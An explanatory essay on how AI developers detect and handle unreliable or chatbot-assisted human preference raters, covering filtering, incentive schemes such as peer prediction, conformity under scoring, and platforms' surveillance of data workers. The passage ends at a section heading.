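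Contractors on OpenAI projects have lost work for using AI to do it, according to Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. One contractor called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, confirmed that it immediately removes people it catches. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI detection tools, because they are unreliable, and to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". The clues include repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work, but most of these are useless when a rater only clicks on A or B. The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions to the rater, which makes cheating harder but makes it harder for an innocent rater to object.

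Estimates of how many people do this vary enormously, partly because they measure different things:

- In April 2026, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported on a study of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies. Fewer than 1% contained text that was probably not written by a human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to take part, objected that outsiders can't check the detector.
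- *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text that they had apparently not typed themselves.
- *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes evident chatbot use in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies.
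- In a survey of 155 researchers by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 44% reported having seen chatbot use in their own crowdsourced data. This is a share of researchers, not of workers.

The Prolific study looked for surveys that software had filled in, while the keystroke study also caught people who pasted in text, so the 1% and 9% figures don't necessarily conflict. All four sources concern research participants, and the detection methods relied mainly on written answers. These sources are therefore weak evidence about professional raters, who earn more and have more to lose, and about preference clicks, which leave no text to examine.

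The people flagged in the keystroke study looked only partly reliable. They outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but their answers to questionnaire scales were less consistent. They may have used a chatbot for the hard questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. A rater who does this with preference labels, for example by pasting in written reasons from a chatbot but guessing at the choice, would still fail a test with repeated items.

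Ordinary agreement rates become misleading as more raters copy a chatbot's answers. Suppose two careful raters agree on 74% of pairs, a chatbot agrees with a careful rater on 64%, and two raters who copy the same chatbot always agree. A few copiers would have the lowest agreement rates and stand out, but each additional copier raises the others' rates. When about 22% of raters are copying, careful raters and copiers have the same average agreement rate, and beyond that the copiers look better.

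Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, devised a score that measures only the agreement between raters that a chatbot's verdicts can't explain. The developer asks a chatbot to judge the same pairs as the raters. The score is how often a rater agrees with a colleague on the same pair, minus how often the rater's answer to one pair matches the colleague's answer to a different pair on which the chatbot gave the same verdict.

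In the example above, a careful rater prefers the first output on 64% of the pairs where the chatbot prefers it. Among these pairs, two careful raters agree 74% of the time when they judge the same pair, but only 0.64² + 0.36² = 54% of the time when they judge different pairs, so each scores the difference, 20 points. A copier always chooses the first output, which matches a careful rater's choice 64% of the time whether or not they judge the same pair, so the copier scores zero. Two copiers also score zero, because they match 100% of the time in both cases.

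Zhang and colleagues tested the score on MultiPref by replacing some of its raters with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows how often each method ranked a genuine rater above a cheater, where guessing would give 50%. In the worst tenth of simulated workforces, each method did no better than the figure in the last column.

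| Method | Average | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 68% | 41% |
| Agreement beyond the chatbot's verdict | 85% | 77% |

In some workforces, the standard methods ranked cheaters above genuine raters more often than not. The new score is much better but far from good enough to justify dismissing someone. If genuine raters' and cheaters' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches half the cheaters will also flag about 7% of genuine raters. If 100 of 1,000 raters were cheating, the developer would catch 50 of them and accuse 64 innocent people.

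The results may also overstate how well the score works. It works best when the developer happens to use the same model as the cheaters. Zhang and colleagues concede that the score can fail against raters who form their own view and then blend it with a chatbot's, though they consider this unlikely in practice. Chatbots newer than GPT-4 may match human preferences more closely, which would leave less human agreement for the score to detect. A low score is a good reason to ask the rater to explain a few choices on a live call.

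### What each response does to the reward model

The effect of each response depends on why the rater stands out. In the earlier example, 100 raters split 82–18 on a pair, which gave a reward gap of about 1.5. Either 20 of them clicked at random and the 80 careful raters split 72–8, or all 100 were careful and 18 preferred the second output.

| Response | Gap if 20 raters click at random | Gap if 18 careful raters dissent |
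|---|---|---|
| Keep every label at full weight | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Halve the weight of those raters | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Remove those raters | 2.2 | No finite value |
| Gap that reflects the careful raters' views | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Removing the random clickers gives the right answer. Removing the dissenters leaves a vote of 82–0, so the reward model learns to treat a contested choice as certain. Training will keep widening the gap between its scores for the two responses until something else stops it, such as a limit on training time. Even halving the dissenters' weight makes the model as confident as if only 10% of careful raters disagreed.

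Sabotage does more damage than carelessness. Cox also spoke to a contractor who works for various AI companies and either chooses at random or deliberately picks the worst output. If the 20 random clickers instead always picked the output they thought was worse, the vote would be about 74–26 and the gap would fall to 1.0. A rater who did this on every pair would fail nearly all the easy known-answer items, but one who did it occasionally would look much like Kim.

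**Rewriting the instructions** changes everyone's labels. If raters split 60–40 only because they read "helpful" differently, a clearer definition might produce a 90–10 split and raise the gap from 0.4 to 2.2. A rewrite can also impose the developer's bias on all the raters, as OpenAI may have done when it told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility. Labels collected under the old wording mean something different, so the developer should keep the two sets apart or have raters relabel a sample.

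**Retraining** suits a rater who has misunderstood a clear rule. Often this just means showing the rater examples. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recounts that in 2019 OpenAI's researchers gave raters about 100 of their own comparisons to explain the task. The developer can then test the rater on new items to see whether the retraining worked. Retraining Lee to prefer practical steps would raise Lee's agreement rate without making the labels more accurate, and the reward model would be trained on data that shows less disagreement than exists.

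**Reassigning** a rater helps when the rater lacks knowledge of the subject. A lawyer who struggles with medical answers may be excellent on contracts. Kim's labels would be just as noisy on another project. Taking Lee off prompts from people in distress keeps Lee's good labels on other topics, but for those people it has the same effect as removing Lee altogether.

**Giving a rater's labels less weight** is a reasonable compromise when the developer can't tell what is wrong. RE-PO and RGPO do this and modestly improved finished models, though perhaps not because they identified unreliable raters. It would be better to discount all of Kim's labels and to discount Lee's only on contested pairs, and only if the developer has decided it wants the majority's view there.

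**Modelling raters separately** keeps the disagreement but needs much more data. Ivey and colleagues built NUTMEG, a version of MACE that estimates one true answer for each group of raters instead of one for everybody. Raters look careless if they depart from their own group's answer, but not if they share it and their group is in the minority. In simulations with 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority group, NUTMEG's estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulated raters behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, with every careful member of a group giving the same answer, so the advantage would probably be smaller with real people.

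Small groups are the hardest to model. When the minority made up 30% of raters, NUTMEG could recover the minority's views with 92% accuracy from five labels per item. At 10%, it would have needed more than 15, partly because nearly 60% of items with five randomly chosen raters would have nobody from the minority. Most preference pairs have far fewer than 15 raters, so a developer would have to choose a small set of contested prompts and pay for many judgments of each.

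Ivey and colleagues also trained classifiers on real labels, grouping raters by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's responses better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or unfiltered labels. For offensiveness, the classifiers didn't differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suspect that people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons that demographic groups don't capture, such as whether swearing makes an encouraging remark offensive. A developer who collects raters' race and age for this purpose intrudes on their privacy and may not get better predictions. Grouping raters by how they answer might avoid both problems, but Ivey and colleagues didn't test it.

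Even if separate models work, the developer still has to decide how the chatbot should answer. A reward model that predicts one score for people like Lee and another for everyone else can show that raters disagree, but not which answer the user should get. The developer might then train the chatbot to offer both comfort and practical steps, or to ask what the user wants.

Removing a rater is the simplest response and the hardest to reverse, especially if the developer also deletes the rater's labels. Storing the labels without training on them would at least allow a later check. Ghafouri and colleagues' filtering changed many harm verdicts, but they didn't test its effect on a reward model.

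The developer can also remove doubtful labels instead of raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses a reward model and a language model to filter and relabel preference pairs. The resulting reward model's performance levelled off at around 74–75% without human guidance, but reached 83% when carefully checked human examples guided the process. This compares two ways of cleaning pairs, so it isn't evidence for or against removing raters. But it suggests that automatic filtering can't replace a modest number of trustworthy human labels, which makes careful raters like Lee more valuable.

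Ghafouri and colleagues also prefer to decide label by label. They would exclude or discount answers that reflect no real preference, redesign questions that lead people to invent one on the spot, and keep genuine preferences even when they conflict. One rater can give all three kinds of answer, so a single decision about everything they labeled will often be too crude.

### When to filter and when to keep dissent

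The case for filtering is strong when an answer can be wrong. If a prompt asks for a drug dose or working code, a rater who prefers the incorrect output isn't offering a valuable minority perspective. Filtering can also protect minorities, because random clicks can drown out a small group's consistent view. In Ivey and colleagues' politeness test, even a simple majority vote gave better results than training on every rater's unfiltered labels.

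The case against filtering is stronger when the label depends on people's own standards, as with offensive jokes, political balance or how to comfort someone. On these questions, a rater's agreement with the majority reflects how common their views are as much as how carefully they work. Removing raters for low agreement can make a dataset look cleaner while making it a less accurate picture of what people think. Fleisig and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real risk.

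What to do about a rater who stands out depends largely on what the developer hired the raters to do. In the role that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls "extension", raters apply the developer's own judgment to more cases than the developer could handle. OpenAI's researchers said explicitly in a 2020 project that they wanted to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". In this role, a rater who disagrees with the developer is doing the job badly, even if the disagreement is thoughtful. But if the developer wants to know what the public would accept, removing that rater discards some of the information the developer is looking for.

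One project often contains both kinds of task, so a single cutoff for all of a rater's work makes little sense. A developer can instead remove raters only for failing on items with clear answers, and only after they fail again on fresh items. Kim, who scored 29 out of 40, would take a second test, while Lee, who scored 39, would not. The developer would treat Lee's answers about users in distress as evidence about the instructions and prompts, not as grounds for removal.

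## How being scored changes what raters report

Scoring raters on agreement can make their labels more alike in two ways. The first is selection, where the developer stops giving work to raters who disagree with the others, so their answers disappear from the data. The second is incentives, where raters who want to keep the work or earn a bonus report the answer they expect others to give. Suppose 100 raters judge replies to users in distress, and 70 prefer practical steps while 30 prefer comfort. The table shows the effect on a typical pair.

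| | Practical–comforting split | Chance that two raters agree | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 70–30 | 58% | 0.85 |
| The developer drops 15 of the 30 | 70–15 | 71% | 1.54 |
| 15 of the 30 hide their preference | 85–15 | 75% | 1.73 |

Agreement rises in both cases, although nobody's judgment has improved. Hidden preferences distort the reward more than dropped raters do, because each one moves a vote from one side to the other. Hidden preferences are also harder to undo, because a developer who kept the dropped raters' labels can restore them, but nobody recorded what the other 15 really thought.

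Removing raters who hold a minority view can also make those who remain look worse in the next audit. At first, a rater who prefers comfort agrees with 29 of the 99 others, or 29%. After the developer drops 15 such raters, the same rater agrees with only 14 of 84, or 17%, without having changed an answer. A filter can change the mix of opinions even if it doesn't target them. For example, the consistency filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tried also made the pooled harm judgments stricter.

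The two routes are connected. Candidates who know how a screening test like InstructGPT's works have a reason to guess what the researchers want, and raters who hear that colleagues lost work for disagreeing may start to conform.

### Paying raters to agree

Suppose a developer pays raters a 10-cent bonus whenever they match a randomly chosen colleague. A rater who prefers output A but expects 70% of the other raters to choose B can expect to earn 3 cents by choosing A and 7 cents by choosing B. Many people would give up the extra 4 cents to say what they think, but fewer would do so if disagreeing with colleagues could lose them their job.

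A bonus for agreeing with other raters may encourage care when a rater expects most of them to share their view, because the honest answer is then also the one that pays. The bonus does harm when the rater expects the others to be wrong. For example, a rater who is a lawyer might be one of the few to notice that one of the outputs cites a court case that doesn't exist. Their label could be the most useful in the batch, but they would be more likely to earn the bonus by withholding it.

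The rater's guess about the others doesn't have to be right. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A but all 100 expect most people to choose B, each earns more by choosing B. All 100 then agree on the answer that most of them think is worse.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem in online reviews. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If the site pays reviewers for matching each other, this buyer will keep quiet about the bad experience.

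### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues' solution, peer prediction, pays people according to how well their report predicts someone else's. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. If one buyer likes the product, the next has a 71% chance of liking it too. If the first buyer dislikes it, the next still has a 54% chance of liking it, so a first buyer paid for agreeing with the next would claim to have liked it.

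Under peer prediction, the site converts each report into a forecast. "Liked it" becomes a forecast that the next buyer has a 71% chance of liking the product, and "disliked it" becomes a forecast of 54%. The reviewer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next buyer's actual report. A reviewer who disliked the product can expect these scores:

- Honest report: 0.54 × ln(0.54) + 0.46 × ln(0.46) = −0.69
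- False report: 0.54 × ln(0.71) + 0.46 × ln(0.29) = −0.75

The honest report scores better because the false one leads to an overconfident forecast. The site can add a constant to make the payments positive, and multiply them to raise the stakes.

This works only under strong assumptions. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about how common good products are and how often buyers like each kind. Reviewers must care only about their average payment, and each must expect the others to be honest. If every reviewer always claims to like the product, each scores ln(0.71) = −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. A reviewer who then reports something else scores worse, so no one has a reason to stop alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling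 Focal*, note that the honest equilibrium typically isn't the one that pays the most.

Differences in taste cause another problem for preference labels. Miller and colleagues say the organiser then has to model different types of rater, and can infer each person's type from their rating history. A developer who adopted peer prediction to protect honest dissent might therefore need detailed rater profiles.

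*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls the assumption that participants share starting beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differing beliefs. Such a pool is easier to assemble from language models than from human raters when only one or two people judge each preference pair.

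### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method that doesn't require the organiser to know people's starting beliefs. Each rater gives their own answer and predicts how the other raters will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the raters predicted.

If raters predict on average that 20% will choose A, and 30% do, choosing A scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and choosing B scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Raters also earn a separate score for accurate predictions. The method assumes that people who hold a view think it is more common than other people do. A rater who prefers A and expects 30% to agree will therefore suspect that the average prediction is lower, and will expect a higher score from choosing A even though most people will choose B.

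Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that the method's guarantee requires the number of raters per item to grow without limit. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater. A later version of the method works with small groups, but it lets everyone earn the maximum reward by always giving the same answer.

Surveys provide some encouraging evidence. In 2012, Leslie John and colleagues asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices, and more admitted it when the survey used the Bayesian truth serum. Few people would falsely confess to bad research, so the extra admissions were probably honest. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) also tested the method, mainly by asking people what they recognised. Admitting to past conduct or recognising a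 name is quite different from judging two long answers, so neither study is strong evidence that the method would work for preference raters.

### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule relies on raters judging many items. It pays a rater for matching a colleague on the same item, then subtracts how often the two would match on unrelated items. A rater who always answers "harmless" gains nothing, because that answer matches a colleague's just as often on a different item.

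Suppose every pair has a comforting output and a practical one, and raters choose the comforting output in 20% of pairs. On the pairs where one particular rater prefers comfort, a colleague chooses it 30% of the time. The rater's expected rewards on such a pair are:

- Choosing comfort: 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1
- Choosing practical steps: 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1

The minority answer now pays better, because the rule rewards a match on an unusual answer more than a match on a common one.

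The rule is less helpful if the software records only "left" or "right" and randomises the sides. Each answer then has a base rate of 50%, so the deduction is always 0.5. A rater who prefers A but thinks 70% of colleagues will choose B expects to score −0.2 for answering honestly and +0.2 for choosing B. The rule still penalises blind clicking compared with careful work, but it no longer protects minority answers. To restore that protection, the developer would have to classify the outputs by the feature that divides raters, which requires knowing what that feature is.

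Even then, the rule would not help Lee, the careful rater from the previous section who almost always prefers comforting answers. If Lee chooses comfort on every pair, Lee's answers match a colleague's 20% of the time, whether they are compared on the same pair or on different pairs, so the reward is zero. Lee could earn more by predicting when other raters will choose comfort and giving the same answers.

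Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid these cases by assuming that each item has one of two true answers, that every careful rater does at least as well as chance at finding it, and that raters can't collude. They prove that under these conditions, no equilibrium pays raters more than the one in which everyone works hard and reports honestly. Raters would earn just as much if they all reversed every answer, but even a small chance of being compared with a trusted honest rater essentially rules that out.

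Chatbots make the no-collusion assumption hard to defend, because raters can coordinate without speaking to each other. Suppose two careful raters are each right 90% of the time and the true answers are evenly split. They agree on 82% of items, compared with 50% by chance, so they earn 0.32 per item. Two raters who paste in the same chatbot's answers agree every time and earn 0.50.

The rule also pays little for careful work on hard items. If both raters are right 60% of the time, they agree on 52% of items and earn 0.02 each. A developer could raise the payments, but in a mixed set, the easy items would still provide nearly all the income.

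Job cutoffs can undermine these rules too. Most of the guarantees concern average payments, but a rater who could lose the job after a bad month cares about more than the average. Suppose the developer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and drops anyone whose total over 20 items is negative. Two honest raters who are each right 70% of the time have a positive expected score, but each has roughly a 25% chance of falling below zero. If everyone always gives the same answer, everyone scores zero and keeps the job.

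Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore propose a stricter standard, under which honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of exceeding any given score as every other strategy does. They find that no existing rule naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and offer a new rule for questions with two possible answers. Miller and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of averaging each rater's score over several fellow raters to reduce the effect of luck.

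Two-option answers cause further trouble if raters' opinions come in degrees. One rater may slightly prefer A while another finds it much better, but both have to click the same button. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that most equilibria of well-known peer-prediction rules no longer hold when opinions vary in this way.

### How people behaved when money was at stake

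*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, describes the first controlled experiment on peer prediction, with 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk. Each player saw a sweet from one of two kinds of house and reported which sweet it was. In one version, honest players could expect $0.91 a round, while players in a group that always claimed to have M&M's would get $1.50 each. The players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of each other's claims after every round. By the last of 20 rounds, about 46% of the groups had settled on always claiming M&M's, and about 5% were honest.

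In another version, the researchers tried to make lying less attractive by paying each player only $0.15 a round when the whole group made the same claim, compared with an expected $0.50 for honesty. Almost no groups settled on a single claim, but none settled on honesty either. When players instead earned a flat $0.90 a round, two-thirds were honest throughout.

This is strong evidence that proving a game has an honest equilibrium doesn't make people play it honestly, but weaker evidence for paying raters a flat rate, because players in the flat-rate version also played alone and saw nobody else's claims. The game also told players that they could claim either sweet, and seeing the sweet took no effort. A preference rater may have to read two long outputs before they can give an honest answer, and flat pay gives a bored rater no extra reason to read them. Gao and colleagues suggest that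 peer prediction may be more useful when honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour.

In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen paid people on Mechanical Turk to do a content-analysis task. Those who had to think about how their peers would answer, and had money at stake, were more accurate, while most other approaches had weak effects. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* lists the experiment's 14 conditions, which included appeals to do the right thing, warnings about checks and a promise of future work. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the researchers say the two that worked best were the Bayesian truth serum and a fine for disagreement.

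So a fine for disagreement can improve accuracy, at least on questions with a right answer that most careful people will find. On those questions, predicting the majority is nearly the same task as finding the truth. The experiment doesn't show that a fine would also help raters choose between two replies to someone who has just lost their job, where there may be no such answer. The wording may also have mattered more than the exact rule, because a bonus for agreement creates much the same incentive as a fine for disagreement but wasn't among the most effective schemes.

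### When observing an expert backfires

Raters may conform even without a bonus if they want the developer to think they are skilled. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, modelled when an employer should avoid watching what an expert does. He distinguished seeing the expert's action from seeing its consequence.

His main example can be applied to raters who look for hidden errors. Half of the outputs contain an error, and half of the raters are skilled, but no rater knows which kind they are. A skilled rater always notices a real error but also suspects errors in half of the sound outputs. An unskilled rater guesses every time. A rater who misses a real error must therefore be unskilled, but a false alarm doesn't show whether a rater is skilled.

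If the employer sees each report and later learns the truth, a rater who wants to look skilled will report an error every time and be right only half the time. Every rater gives the same answer, so the employer learns nothing about who is skilled. If the employer sees only whether each report was right, the rater does best by reporting honestly, and is right 62.5% of the time. A correct report raises the probability that the rater is skilled from 50% to 60%.

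Developers can't follow this advice literally, because the labels are what they are buying. A single preference label also seldom has a consequence that anyone can check. Items with known answers come closest, because they let a developer score raters on whether they were right instead of whether their answers look like a good rater's. In Prat's model, information about consequences and information about actions complement each other, so watching raters' answers is riskiest for contested preferences, where developers have nothing else to judge raters by.

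Scoring raters on how often they are right can also make their ratings worse. Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, show that letting an employer see the consequences of decisions can lead to worse decisions when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's answer gives a lethal drug dose. A rater scored on the number of correct judgments should call the answer safe, but the developer would much rather have a false alarm than a missed danger. The scoring therefore needs to penalise missed dangers more heavily than false alarms.

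### Central bankers on the record

The best field evidence on this kind of scrutiny comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. Its members believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings after preparing the minutes. In October 1993, they learned that staff had kept transcripts, and the Fed soon agreed to publish past and future transcripts with a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, the chair, had warned that publicity would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

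*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared what 19 members said before and after the change. Newer members have more to gain from looking competent, so the researchers measured how much more their behaviour changed than that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. This comparison removes the effects of anything that influenced all members equally, such as a recession.

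In the discussion of the economy, which members prepared for in advance, the newer members' use of numbers rose by about 48% relative to the veterans', and they covered a wider range of topics. In the less scripted discussion of setting interest rates, their statements fell by about 34% and their questions by about 52%. They also covered fewer topics and used less language associated with dissent. The researchers interpret the first set of changes as better preparation and the second as conformity.

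The evidence on dissent is the weakest. The measure uses the topics members discuss to estimate how likely they are to disagree, and the effect was only about 3.5%. When the researchers instead used an existing record of whether members had voiced dissent, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation probably outweighed conformity. After the change, newer members had more influence on the topics their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, went on to discuss. But this doesn't prove that the meetings led to better decisions.

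A developer could reasonably expect both effects among raters, better preparation and a shift toward the expected answer, with the largest changes among new raters. The balance may well be worse than it was for the committee members, who faced publication five years later and could explain themselves at length. A rater may lose work within days and often reports only a click, which the rater can very easily change to match the expected answer but which leaves little room to show better preparation.

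### Raters who defer to the client

Raters may also conform to the client's view instead of each other's. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images. They found that the interests and priorities of people higher up strongly shaped the raters' work. Those people imposed arbitrary categories, and the companies largely treated this as natural.

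Miceli and colleagues' fieldwork is good evidence that deference can be a normal part of the job, not just a response to bonuses. Raters who routinely defer may therefore say "no" when a developer asks whether they feel pressure to conform. But the study can't show how common such deference is among preference raters, or how much of it comes from scoring. Deferring to the developer's interpretation also isn't a fault if the developer hired raters to apply its own standards.

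Deference becomes a problem when the developer wants the rater's own opinion. The economist Canice Prendergast analysed this in a 1993 theory of "yes men", employees who say what they think the boss believes. A rater who has read the instructions and seen which colleagues get more work has both a view of the outputs and a guess about the client's view. Miller and colleagues accept that, in Prendergast's model, no scoring rule can separate the rater's own view from that guess using a single report. They suggest asking about each separately. For example, a rater could say which answer they prefer and then which one they think the client would prefer.

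Prendergast also considered making pay independent of the report. In his model, this produces complete honesty and minimum effort. A developer faces much the same trade-off between honesty and effort. It could ease this trade-off by paying a flat rate for contested preferences and tying any bonus to known-answer items, where effort improves the score and a dissenting opinion shouldn't lower it.

### Testing for conformity among preference raters

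*Trick or Treat* tested sweets, Shaw and colleagues tested content analysis, and Hansen and colleagues studied central bankers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) comes closer, modelling how preference raters produce labels and analysing ways to monitor and pay them. It argues that unmonitored raters will save effort by answering at random. This is a good reason to check raters, but it concerns effort, and a rater who hides a minority opinion may be working hard. There still seems to be no direct experiment on whether scoring makes preference raters conform.

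A developer could test this with 200 raters. At first, everyone would earn a flat rate and judge 40 contested pairs among their other work. Two weeks later, the developer would tell a randomly chosen half that their bonus now depended on agreement, and show everyone the same 40 pairs again. The developer would keep all 200 raters until the end, so that changes in who was rating could not explain the result.

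In both groups, some dissenting answers would change to the majority answer, since people often reverse close judgments. If 30% changed in the flat-rate group and 45% in the scored group, the effect of scoring would be the difference, 15 percentage points. If raters dissent on about 30% of the pairs, each group would supply roughly 1,200 dissenting answers, enough to detect a difference that large.

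The developer could also include pairs in which the more fluent output contains an error that most people miss. If scored raters who caught the error the first time switch to the fluent output, the bonus is making the labels less accurate. If scored raters catch more errors than before, the extra care may be worth some conformity on these pairs, though not necessarily on the contested ones.

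## What data-work platforms record about raters

Most of the checks described so far need only the labels and a record of when each rater made them. Platforms collect much more, partly to decide whom to pay and to verify that the person working is the one they hired. Invisible Technologies' *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers contractors who do AI training work on its platform, Meridial. While they work, the company can log which applications they use, their mouse and keyboard activity, and the length of each session. It may also record the full screen and use the webcam, which is compulsory on some tasks, to measure their faces, track their eyes and check that they are present.

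The company normally deletes screen recordings and webcam data after 14 days. It keeps other activity data and identity records for up to three years after a contractor last uses the platform, and can keep data about banned accounts indefinitely. One passage in its policy allows only the company's quality and compliance staff to see the recordings, but another lets the company share them with clients whose contracts require it.

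Scale AI's platform, Outlier, seems to have expanded its identity checks. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), as updated in July 2024, mentions proof of identity "in certain instances". Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to collect selfies, video and facial measurements at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter".

Outlier also monitors screens on some projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2026 notice under which the software captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. A 40-hour week would produce about 2,400 images, which could include private messages or other people's details. Scale AI deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days. Automated detection can lead to a suspension or withheld pay, and in severe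 cases a single image can be enough.

These records differ greatly in how much they reveal about a rater's judgment:

| Record | Quality of judgments | Billing or fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to repeated, known-answer and shared items | Direct evidence | Can expose random clicking |
| Reviewers' scores | Useful if the reviewers are reliable | Little |
| Time spent on each item | Reveals labels made too fast for reading | Needed for hourly pay |
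| Identity documents and face checks | Indirect: helps tie labels to one person | Strong evidence against impersonation |
| Screen images | Can reveal a chatbot in another window | Can support a claim for hours worked |
| Keystrokes and mouse movement | Very little | Weak evidence that someone was working |
| Eye tracking | Unproven for preference labels | Some evidence that someone was present |
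| Advertising trackers | None | None |

Of the more intrusive records, screenshots are the easiest to justify as a check on quality, because they can show a rater copying a chatbot's answers, and raters who do this can pass most of the usual checks. But screenshots don't capture a chatbot used on a phone, which is an easy way for a rater to avoid detection.

### How an activity score penalises reading

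In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes joining an unnamed AI training platform in late 2025 and having to install software that tracked time and scored productivity. Salomons didn't object to the time tracking, since some people would misreport their hours. But the score counted mouse movement as work, and anyone who scored below 65% risked restricted access to tasks.

Suppose such software divides time into 10-second intervals and counts an interval as active if the rater touches the mouse or keyboard. Reading two 300-word outputs takes about 15 intervals, and choosing one and typing a reason takes another three. A careful rater who scrolls during only five of the reading intervals is active in 8 of 18, a score of 44%. A rater who skims both outputs in 30 seconds, scrolling the whole time, and then types a reason scores 100%. With a 65% cutoff, the platform would restrict the careful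 rater and keep the one who skimmed.

Salomons began habitually moving the mouse while reading, and stopped taking tasks that involved reading or watching video. Moving the mouse this way makes the activity records useless as evidence of attention. Avoiding those tasks could do more damage to the labels, because if careful raters avoid long outputs, the platform has to leave them to people who worry less about the score or are better at faking activity.

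This is one person's account of work that was mostly matching images and writing prompts, and it doesn't show how many platforms use such a score. But the problem would arise wherever the job requires reading and the software counts workers as idle when they are still.

### Sold and shared accounts

Platforms have good reason to check identity, because people buy, sell and rent accounts. Pay on Outlier depends on the worker's country, so a European or American account is valuable to someone in a country with lower rates. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade these accounts.

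The reporters posed as a Spanish resident and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in their name. He used a residential proxy, a service that made his internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home in Spain. He claimed to obtain ten accounts a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. In another test, they posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings to whoever did the work. One man who replied said a Canadian owner already gave him 50%, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

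These people had reasons to exaggerate, and one seller took $100 from the reporters and delivered nothing. The investigation is therefore good evidence that a market for accounts exists, but it doesn't show how many labels come from traded accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that everyone must pass identity verification before starting work, and that it also uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud.

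Account sharing also undermines a rater audit. Suppose two people share an account and divide its items at random. Each gives the same answer to a repeated item 90% of the time, but they agree with each other only 73% of the time. About half the repeats will go to the person who first judged the item and half to the other, so the account's self-consistency will be about 82%. An auditor would mistake two good raters for one mediocre one. If someone bought access to the account and is posing as a doctor or lawyer, the developer may also be paying for expertise it isn't getting.

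A single identity check at sign-up doesn't stop someone else from using the account, because the real owner can pass it and then hand over the password. Repeated face checks make some sense for this reason, but an owner who shares the earnings can still turn up for an occasional check. Constant webcam monitoring would make that harder, but it would invade honest raters' privacy much more. Neither method shows whether the person on camera is judging carefully.

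### The complaints against Outlier

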